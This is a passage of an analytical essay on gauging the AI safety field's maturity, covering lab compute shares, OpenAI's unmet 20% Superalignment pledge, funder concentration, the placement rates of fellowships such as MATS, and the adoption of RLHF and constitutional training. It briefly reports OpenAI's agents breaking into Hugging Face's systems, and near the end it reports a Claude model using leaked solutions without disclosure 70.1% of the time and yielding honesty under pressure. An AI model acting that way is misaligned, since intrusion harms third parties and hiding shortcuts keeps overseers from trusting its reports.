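Measuring safety's share of computing power also undercounts research that needs little of it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise.

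Turning the 6% into dollars requires guessing how much of Anthropic's computing budget goes to research. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the company's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, including the cost of running Claude for customers. If research took a third of that total, and 6% of that third went to safety, Anthropic spent about $180 million on computing for safety in six months. That is roughly the rate at which Coefficient committed money to the whole field in 2025, and it excludes Anthropic's salaries. The true figure could easily be half or double, but a grant total still probably covers only a modest part of what the world spends on AI safety.

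Outsiders have also tried to estimate the companies' priorities from their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of each company's research outputs into safety, capabilities and other work. Titles are a poor guide to spending, because a safety paper may cost very little and an expensive training run may produce no paper.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20%?

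The best-known pledge of safety resources is OpenAI's 2023 promise to its Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It is a good test of whether pledges can serve as data. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, written the month of the pledge, described it as 20% of the company's computing resources. OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips.

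According to Quartz, one person told reporters that OpenAI had also never established whether the team would get 20% a year for four years or 5% a year.

In May 2024, just after OpenAI had dissolved the team, about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the company had never kept the promise. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips, even though the team's computing budget never came close to 20%. Nearly two years later, Tech Brew reported that the New Yorker had put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is at most a tenth of what OpenAI promised if the promise meant 20% a year, and between a fifth and two-fifths if it meant 5% a year. OpenAI might have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, but it dissolved the team first.

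Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, renewed the pledge in August 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, the company would now devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures. Those resources no longer had to go to one research team, so OpenAI could count filters, monitoring and much of the work of refining its products. It doesn't appear to have published a figure showing whether it reached 20%.

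Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system for OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power that work uses. This figure is unrelated to the earlier pledge. If the covered work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would use another 2% of the total.

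Slowing down a risky model doesn't necessarily free up resources for safety either. In the week after OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments, the chips allocated to that class of model fell by 59%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Other classes of model took up about 85% of the freed chips.

A pledge is useful as data only if it specifies the total, the period and the recipient, and someone later reports what the recipient got. OpenAI's pledge showed that in 2023 the company wanted to be seen as taking alignment seriously. But if the New Yorker's figure is right, recording the pledge as 20% would have overstated the actual share by a factor of ten or more.

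### How spending can double without twice the work

Even accurate spending figures are a weak measure of maturity, because prices change. Consider an invented research nonprofit whose budget doubles while its staff grow by a fifth:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 | 60 |
| Average cost per person | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Total staff cost | $10M | $18M |
| Computing power | $5M | $12M |
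| Total spending | $15M | $30M |

Only $2 million of the extra $15 million was needed to hire ten more people at the old rate. Higher pay took $6 million and computing took the other $7 million. This spending may have helped the nonprofit, since better pay can stop good researchers from leaving for a frontier company and $7 million of extra computing can pay for a lot of experiments. But if the price of computing has risen 2.4-fold, the nonprofit's $12 million computing budget buys only what $5 million bought the year before.

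Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries. That is reasonable when they compete with companies for computing and staff, but it means grant totals may rise much faster than the amount of research. Coefficient calls the dollar figures a proxy and expects to keep turning down good proposals.

Donors also take time to spend the money they announce, and some of it is never spent. Manifund cites a report from September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. Any of these figures could correctly be reported as the foundation's giving. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money apparently never arrived and the pledge has disappeared from the fund's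 website.

Coefficient's totals also count commitments. In 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three, or about $35 million and $23 million a year. Some of the 2026 total will therefore pay for work in 2029. If commitments rise sharply one year and stay flat the next, grantees' spending could still rise in both years.

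### What if the largest funder left?

A field's total budget doesn't show how many funders decide where the money goes, or how much the field would lose if one of them withdrew. Suppose two fields each receive $100 million a year. The first gets $70 million from one funder and $10 million from each of three others. The second gets $10 million from each of ten funders.

If the concentrated field loses its largest funder, it keeps $30 million, and the remaining funders would have to more than triple their giving to make up the loss. Most of its organisations would probably close or shrink, and trained people would move to other work. If the evenly funded field loses a funder, it keeps $90 million, and the other nine could restore its budget by giving 11% more.

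Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each funder's share. The index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 for a field where one funder provides 70% of the money and three others provide 10% each, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for a field with ten equal funders. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.9 for the first field and 10 for the second.

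AI safety in 2025 looked much like the concentrated field. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the listed grants, or 67% using the lowest of its three totals, and the index was about 1.8 equal funders. In the 2026 forecasts, Coefficient's share falls to 54% and the index rises to 3. The other listed funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, 50% more than all the listed funders, including Coefficient, gave in 2025. If those forecasts hold, the field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient even though Coefficient is giving more.

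But separate funders may not be independent. Moskovitz is also supplying $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that it also directed over $200 million across all its causes that year from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

The funders' wealth may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other main donor, are heavily exposed to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and donors employed by AI companies clearly are. Chen asks what would happen if the companies lost 80% of their value. In that case, if all ten donors in the evenly funded field had their wealth in AI shares and cut their giving in proportion, the field would lose $80 million, more than the concentrated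 field loses when its main funder leaves. One commenter replied that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled, but share prices can also collapse while the technology keeps improving.

The exposure could soon grow. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done. Even 1% of that sum would be about as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their valuations.

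A dominant funder such as Coefficient affects the field even if it never leaves. Its grantees include Redwood Research, Epoch AI, BlueDot and, as Kidd notes, MATS. They count as separate institutions in a headcount, but one change in Coefficient's strategy could hurt them all. Coefficient has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Researchers whose ideas don't appeal to a few dozen grantmakers may have no other source of large grants.

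### The case for a committed main funder

A young field may be better off with one committed funder than with ten cautious ones. Someone has to fund the work before the subject is respectable, and ten donors may each wait for the others. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago to reduce AI risk, when few large donors were interested. They intend to give away the vast majority of their fortune, and had about $21 billion left, counting both Moskovitz's personal wealth and their foundation. That would cover $1 billion a year for two decades even without growth, although AI safety has to share it with global health, which has received more of their money so far.

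A single funder can also move quickly. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on a panel of part-time evaluators, brought in a second funder for its 2026 round. The head of the organisation that runs it admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended were not funded.

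China has no such donor, and independent AI safety work there has almost no money, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, even though the country has 539 billionaires. Charity law gives the Communist Party leadership over philanthropic work, which makes it hard to finance independent organisations. As a result, most of the work that survives is what the government, universities or paying customers want. Graduates who care about AI risk are expected to find a "real" job eventually.

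This is a good argument for having a main funder early on, but it gets weaker as the field grows. Whether a main funder has helped a field mature depends partly on whether other donors follow. In July 2026 an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been involved for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many new donors. A few have appeared since, including Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who committed €50 million in September.

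New donors also need organisations to fund. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety policy in Washington consists of a handful of advocacy organisations with similar tactics, and that giving them large sums could provoke a backlash against the whole cause. Coefficient's answer is to fund new organisations before the money arrives. Its programme, Project Tailwind, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

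## Do training fellowships such as MATS show that the field is growing?

A training fellowship is a paid or mentored programme, usually lasting a few months, that prepares people for AI safety work. Donors have put at least $70 million into such programmes, and thousands of people have taken part. Organisers often cite the placement rate, which is the share of former participants who go on to work in the field. But even a fellowship with a high placement rate adds researchers to the field only if they would not have joined without it, and almost nobody has checked whether they would have.

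### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security) is a nonprofit that brings fellows to Berkeley or London to do a research project under a more experienced researcher. Many of the mentors work at frontier AI companies or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. According to MATS, the Winter 2027 cohort will last 12 weeks, and fellows will receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

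MATS selects fellows in stages. Applicants first write about themselves and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments on AI models then take one or two standardised assessments, which can include a coding test of three to five hours. Finally, mentors rank the candidates for their own projects, often after interviews, and a matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants'.

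Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a MATS research manager. After the initial programme, they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue, so a typical fellow spends 9 to 15 months in the programme. A count of people working in AI safety could easily include fellows in the extension, although they don't have a job yet.

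The programme has grown quickly. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the first full-scale cohort, and MATS's *Summer 2025* and MATS's *Summer 2026* give the figures for two later ones:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

In 2026, MATS also added an autumn cohort and began running three fellowships a year.

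Applications to MATS have grown much faster than places. The acceptance rate fell from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025, according to *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) and the discussion below it. With 31 fellows in 2022 and 98 in 2025, these rates imply that applications rose from roughly 90 to 2,300. Kidd, who runs MATS, also wrote that applications were growing by more than 50% a year. If that continued, at least 3,400 people applied for the 120 places in Summer 2026, and no more than 3.5% got in. Many other fellowships are just as selective, with acceptance rates below 3% according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026).

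These figures show that many people want to do AI safety research, but they overstate the number because one person can apply to several fellowships and reapply the next year. MATS encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts those who have applied many times before. Kidd estimates that the number of people working in AI safety research is growing by 25% a year, at most about half the growth rate of applications.

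The fellows may have changed too. One critic of Kidd's post thought that the typical fellow had become weaker with each recent cohort, and that half couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings and coding scores had consistently risen, but accepted that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. Most mentors want people who can carry out research quickly, so a programme that lets mentors choose the fellows will produce that kind of researcher. The total number of alumni doesn't show this change.

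### How many fellows stay in the field?

Before the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS had 527 alumni. It claimed that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. If the 10% covers all 527, that is about 53 founders, but start-ups often have more than one founder, so the number of start-ups is probably lower. MATS also counts more than 30 initiatives founded by alumni, some of which may not be companies.

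MATS more recently reported that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field. This figure includes the 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find work, so it doesn't prove that people are leaving. But if 80% of the older alumni still work in the field, the share among 2025 graduates must be below 75%.

A placement rate can depend heavily on who replies to the survey. In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 46% (72 people) responded, and 78% of those respondents were working on alignment. The share among all the alumni surveyed could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did.

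Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left the field probably have less reason to answer a survey about AI safety careers. If the alumni who didn't reply were half as likely as the others to work on alignment, the true share was 57%. MATS has since looked into where each former fellow ended up, using mostly public information, so its newer figures may not have this problem.

The 78% figure also depends on what counts as work. It combines the 49% who had jobs or internships in alignment with the 29% who did alignment research independently. An independent researcher may have a generous grant or may be living on savings while looking for a job. One former fellow told MATS that they had applied for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on.

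The gap between working on AI safety and having a job in it was even bigger in a later group. MATS followed up the 36 fellows in one 2024 extension. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6%, or about two people, were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for PhDs and 17% had not found employment. The group's placement rate could be 61% if it includes everyone working full-time on safety, or 6% if it includes only those hired by technical safety organisations.

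Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships across the field, including MATS, GovAI's governance fellowship and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, and found that about 80% worked in AI safety. He warned that this figure was only a rough indication. He had produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

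His sample also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who has moved to an ordinary software job may well drop a safety fellowship from their profile. If Clay found half of all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if he found a third, from 27% to 93%. His result also doesn't provide much independent support for MATS's 80% figure, because 218 of the 647 were MATS fellows.

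### What do the programmes publish about their results?

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows programme. The specialist looked for the information a reader would need to judge each programme's results.

| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
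| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for its survey | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define those roles or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a London research programme, gives a figure of 90%, but only in its recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, claims 70% in an appeal for donations. Talos's figure is easier to interpret because it includes the counts, 58 of 83 alumni.

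The auditor sympathised with the organisers, most of whom run small programmes and have no training in evaluation. One group, ML4Good, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and an attempt to estimate what happened to the people who didn't reply. ML4Good hopes to add a comparison group with its next cohort.

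Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suspected that it did so because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to. That is probably right, but it also means donors have given large sums without asking for public evidence.

Donors may have seen private evidence about MATS's impact. Kidd replied to the audit that Coefficient Giving had investigated it in detail several times but never released the investigations. Coefficient employs many of the people who know enough about AI safety to judge such a programme, so its investigations might be better than an outsider's. A critic answered that a funder's job is to find the best available grant, which is related to measuring what a programme caused but isn't the same. If the investigations stay private, other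 donors can't check them and other programmes can't learn from them.

Kidd agreed that an analysis by a capable independent team would be better than one by MATS or its funders. Kidd would fund an independent evaluator for AI safety, but sees an obvious conflict of interest in doing so. Such an evaluator could observe whether someone got a job, but would need some knowledge of the field to judge whether the job was worth doing. It could not observe whether a catastrophe had become less likely.

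### When does a placement make the field bigger?

The auditor argued that a placement counts as growth only if the fellow would not have entered the field without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good for the job. Otherwise, the programme has moved people around without adding anyone to the field.

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 80 of them work in AI safety 18 months later. The organisers can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80%, but the number of people they have added might be much smaller:

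| | People |
|---|---|
| Working in AI safety after 18 months | 80 |
| Would have entered the field anyway | 50 |
| Entered because of the fellowship | 30 |
| Took jobs that someone equally good would have filled | 20 |
| Added to the field | 10 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 20 of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, and employers would have filled a quarter of the other 60 jobs equally well without the fellowship, it has added 45 people, though the placement rate is still 80%.

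The only evidence for the first condition comes from asking fellows. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers hides how many people were fairly sure. People can also write the most common type of publication, a post on the online forum LessWrong, without a fellowship.

The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have come to MATS without any stipend. The auditor thought this might be the most important result, since people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But they would still have had to find a mentor. Kidd suggests that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for their own funding, move to a research hub and hope that a senior researcher answered their emails. Some would have succeeded, but it is hard to believe that all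 of them would.

No programme in the audit had published anything about the second condition. The closest evidence the auditor found came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which identified 15 cases where it had helped an employer hire somebody the employer was not otherwise considering. A fellowship could get similar evidence by asking employers whom they would have hired instead.

The second condition matters less for founders, because they create jobs that didn't exist before. According to MATS, Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, believes that Apollo Research almost certainly would not have happened without the programme. A handful of such cases could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. But new organisations still compete with others for staff and money, so not all of their headcount is growth in the field.

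Fellowships can also help employers without adding people to the field. In interviews with MATS, hiring managers said they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. A fellowship lets a mentor observe a person's work for three months, which saves employers time and may prevent bad hires. The auditor accepted that this was a real benefit, but a placement rate doesn't measure it.

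### Is speed a good enough reason?

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and accepts that some of them would have got there anyway. It therefore picks the strongest applicants, even though they are the most likely to succeed without it. They would presumably take a better option, such as a job at Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute, if they had one.

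Faster entry into the field can be valuable. Suppose that the 50 fellows in the first example who would have entered anyway did so six months earlier because of the fellowship, and that their jobs would otherwise have stood empty. The field then makes a one-time gain of 25 years of work. The ten people whom the fellowship added contribute ten years of work every year, so they match that gain after two and a half years. Faster entry may therefore be about as valuable as new entrants to someone who expects transformative AI within three years, as some people in the field do, but new entrants matter far more to someone thinking about the next 20 years.

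This argument doesn't remove the need for evidence. MATS's survey found that 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These figures are again the fellows' own guesses. As the auditor pointed out, the time until someone's first job in the field is easy to observe, so MATS could compare its fellows with similar applicants it rejected.

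### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The auditor proposed making this comparison with a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Someone who scored 71 is probably about as able and motivated as someone who scored 69, but only one of them gets in. If 60% of the people just above the line work full-time in AI safety 18 months later, and 40% of those just below it do, the fellowship probably caused the 20-percentage-point difference. The 60% placement rate for these fellows would be three times as large as that effect.

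The method relies on scores near the cutoff depending partly on luck, and there is some evidence that they do. A senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers changed many of the original ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest was originally rated "below average".

The comparison would also take little work, because the programmes already have the scores and evaluators could find most people's jobs online without a survey. Evaluators would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data. Clay found only a third to a half of alumni by searching LinkedIn for their fellowships, so evaluators should search for each applicant by name.

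The biggest problem is that the cohorts are small. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA, a training course for research engineers, takes about 30. Suppose a study compared 30 people just above the admission cutoff with 30 just below it, and found that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second worked in the field. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 45 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with a large effect or none. A study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points.

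The auditor therefore suggested pooling several programmes. That would show whether fellowships in general work, but not whether any particular one does. Readers might also mistake an inconclusive result for proof of failure.

MATS is now large enough to reach 100 people in each group within a few years, but its admissions process makes the comparison harder. Mentors choose people for their own projects, so there is no single cutoff, and an applicant whom one mentor narrowly rejects might have been another mentor's first choice. MATS could instead compare people just above and below the pass mark on the standardised tests earlier in the process, but most of those who pass still don't get a place.

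Rejected applicants also try again, at MATS or elsewhere. If half of those just below the cutoff got into a similar fellowship within a year, the study would mainly compare people who did a fellowship sooner with people who did one later, and would understate the effect of fellowships. Evaluators could reduce this problem by recording every fellowship each applicant attends.

Several people objected that the method measures the wrong fellows. A member of ML4Good wrote that its programme mainly exists for the best three participants in a group of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th shows nothing about those three. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference for applicants near the cutoff. This is possible, but testing it would take a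 different study. The comparison is most useful for deciding whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70, and less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

A lottery would avoid some of these problems. One commenter suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for a single round, then follow both those it chose and those it didn't. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who only want to work with people they have picked, and that weaker matches would waste their time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. The results would also take 6 to 18 months. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but the auditor answered that a study of past applicants wouldn't change who gets in or take up mentors' time.

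A programme could study its past applicants privately and publish the analysis only if the result was flattering. A lottery planned in public would avoid this problem. The auditor recommended that programmes publicly register their outcome measures and methods before looking at the data, and that whoever classifies applicants' jobs should not know which of them got in.

### Where do 2,000 fellows a year go?

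Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them stayed in AI safety, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, more than the roughly 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count. If Kidd is right that deployed research talent grows by 25% a year, a field of 1,100 would gain only about 275 people a year.

One explanation is that the field is larger than McAleese's count. Kidd estimates 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs. At that size, 25% growth would add 500 to 1,000 people a year, which is closer but still too few.

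The number of fellows also rises each time the same person finishes another fellowship. In Clay's dataset, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 12.4% had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset. If 12.4% of the people finishing in 2026 had also been fellows before, between about 1,750 and 2,200 were new. The real number of new fellows is probably lower, since people are less likely to mention a less prestigious programme on LinkedIn. Repeating isn't necessarily wasteful, because some people need six months of training and others need three.

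Most fellowships are also unlike MATS, whose Summer 2026 cohort made up only 5% or 6% of the year's expected total of fellows. SPAR, for example, accepted about 300 people in one recent round, but it is remote, takes part-timers and pays no stipend. Many participants in such programmes presumably return to their degrees or jobs. Żurek thinks the share of all fellows who stay in the field is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

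Some fellows will join the field later. A person who finishes in August 2026 may spend a year in an extension or several years on a PhD. Others replace people who leave, which doesn't increase the size of the field.

A rough calculation can combine these explanations. Suppose 2,000 new people finish a fellowship, the field has 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs and grows by 25%, and a tenth of its staff leave each year. There would be room for 700 to 1,400 newcomers, or 35% to 70% of the fellows. With McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, there would be room for only 385, or 19%. Funding rose steeply in 2026, so the field may have grown by more than 25%, but some jobs will also have gone to people who never did a fellowship. A placement rate of 80% across all programmes therefore looks too high, unless it includes many people who are still studying or working unpaid.

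Fellows can also inflate a headcount while they are training. If 2,000 people each did 12 weeks of full-time research, their work would add up to about 460 FTEs over the year, or two-fifths of McAleese's total. Fellows contribute real research, but a field that gets so much of its work from three-month placements is less stable than one with the same number of permanent staff.

### A shortage of senior people

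Fellowships do not train people for most of the jobs that AI safety organisations find hardest to fill. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a major obstacle for technical organisations was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so an organisation may have the money to hire ten people but nobody to manage them. It then hires only those who need hardly any supervision, and the others do not get the experience they need to become senior.

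AI may be making this worse. The interviewees found that experienced engineers notice when AI coding agents write bad code, and so get much more out of them than juniors do. They expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years. If they are right, fellowships could keep growing while there are fewer jobs for their graduates.

There seem to be enough people willing to mentor, but too few with the time and experience to do it well. MATS had 4.4 fellows per mentor in 2022 and only 1.2 in 2026. It also turns potential mentors away, since 115 people applied to mentor in Summer 2025 and the cohort had 57 mentors. These figures seem to contradict the shortage, but a mentor may give a fellow just an hour a week for three months, while a manager is responsible for someone's work for years. In the 2024 survey, MATS found that the less useful mentors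 generally had very little time or less experience.

Żurek says research managers and heads of operations are especially hard to find, even though research managers don't need to be great researchers. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to grow. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. Żurek's evidence for some of these shortages comes from unpublished data and five interviews, but it fits what employers have reported elsewhere.

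Few fellowships train people for such roles. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, counted about 20 research fellowships and only seven for other work, which would train around 300 people in 2026. They found that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or another generalist may attract hundreds, of whom five or fewer meet the main requirements. They were announcing a new programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

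The field may be partly responsible for the shortage. Experienced people who have tried to move into AI safety from government, technology and other sectors describe slow and confusing hiring. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers judge candidates by the events they have attended and whether they know the community's vocabulary, which favours insiders. One commenter disputed Żurek's claim that almost no outside groups have experience in building a field, pointing to the environmental and labour movements, which have been doing it for generations.

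We would also expect a fast-growing field to be short of senior people. If AI safety grows by 25% a year, at most a third of the people in it can have been there for five years. At 50% a year, at most 13% can. More fellows will lower that share for a while, so the number of fellows can rise while the shortage of managers worsens, and both can be signs of growth. Neither is a sign of maturity, because a mature field has enough experienced people to train its newcomers and run its organisations.

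Counting the former fellows who now supervise other people would therefore be more informative. Krishnan's argument that institutions matter because they let a discipline reproduce itself applies to fellowships too. Hobbhahn came to MATS as a fellow, founded an organisation that employs researchers, and returned to MATS as a mentor. If a few hundred of the people who finish in 2026 have done something similar by 2031, the fellowships will have helped the field mature, whatever their placement rates were.

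## Which safety techniques are used in deployed AI systems, and what does adoption prove?

A field could have plenty of staff, grants and fellows without changing any products. Adoption in production measures whether companies use a safety technique in AI systems that customers or staff use, and not only in experiments. This is appealing evidence of maturity because engineers with deadlines have little patience for methods that don't work. But they may value a method for reasons unrelated to safety.

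### A ladder of adoption

Adoption has degrees, which form a rough ladder:

| Stage | Evidence that a technique has reached it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tried in a paper | Published results | Whether it works outside the experiment |
| Used in testing before release | A system card that gives the method and findings for a named model | Whether a bad finding would have changed the release |
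| Used to train or run a released model | A system card or technical report; for some safeguards, outsiders' attempts to get round them | How much of the model's behaviour is due to the technique |
| Used by several companies | Separate documents from each company | Whether they mean the same thing by the same name |
| Required by a rule | The text of a law, standard or government order | Whether anyone checks |

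The order isn't strict. A company may use a technique for years before publishing anything about it, and a legislature could require a technique that only one company has tried.

Most evidence for the middle of the ladder comes from system cards, the documents that companies publish with their models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. These are much better evidence about testing than about training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, runs to more than 200 pages, but only about one describes how Anthropic trained the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, found no meaningful changes in that part of the November card. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself. Outsiders can try a released model and catch some false claims about its behaviour, but they can't check a description of its training.

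Companies' safety frameworks are weaker evidence because they describe how companies plan to handle dangerous capabilities. xAI's framework lists filters on its models' inputs and outputs, but the Future of Life Institute found that the framework doesn't tie these safeguards to its own risk thresholds.

Four techniques show how far AI safety research has progressed. None has clearly reached the final stage, where the law requires its use, because laws such as California's SB 53 make companies explain how they assess their safeguards but largely let them choose the techniques.

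### Learning from human feedback

This method trains a model on people's judgements instead of a fixed rule for success. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. They then adjust the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, without writing down what a backflip was. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion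 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have described their own versions. It went from a paper to common practice in about six years. Anthropic's September card briefly mentions that crowd workers help improve the models through "preference selection".

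Ouyang and colleagues could measure the method's effect because they compared models with and without it. System cards rarely allow this comparison, because they describe a finished model whose behaviour depends on everything the company did to it. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the standing instructions it adds in its own app, the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 97.09% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic grades strictly, and many failures were answers about illegal drugs that discouraged their use but gave too much detail. With the standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.53% of harmful requests.

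Anthropic presumably trained both models on human preferences, so a list of techniques in use would look the same for both. It would not show the decline, or that a page of instructions mostly fixed it.

### Training on written principles

Paying people to compare outputs is slow, and their choices don't show their reasons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced part of this work with a model guided by 16 written principles. The model wrote an answer, criticised it using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then chose between pairs of answers in place of people, again using the principles. Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than an equally helpful model trained on human feedback alone.

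Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. The old constitution listed principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, according to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. The new constitution generally puts safety first when Claude's aims conflict. The September system card confirms that Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 to behave in line with it. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method at OpenAI, which trains models on the text of the company's safety rules and teaches them to reason about those rules before answering. At least two companies therefore train models on written principles, though both the principles and the training differ.

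The results are mixed. The constitution sets high standards of honesty, but Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. When instructed to, the model produced an argument that the moon landing was faked, after its reasoning had described the claim as false but likely to do little harm. In another test, Anthropic gave the model coding tasks whose solutions could be found in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without disclosing it 70.1% of the time.

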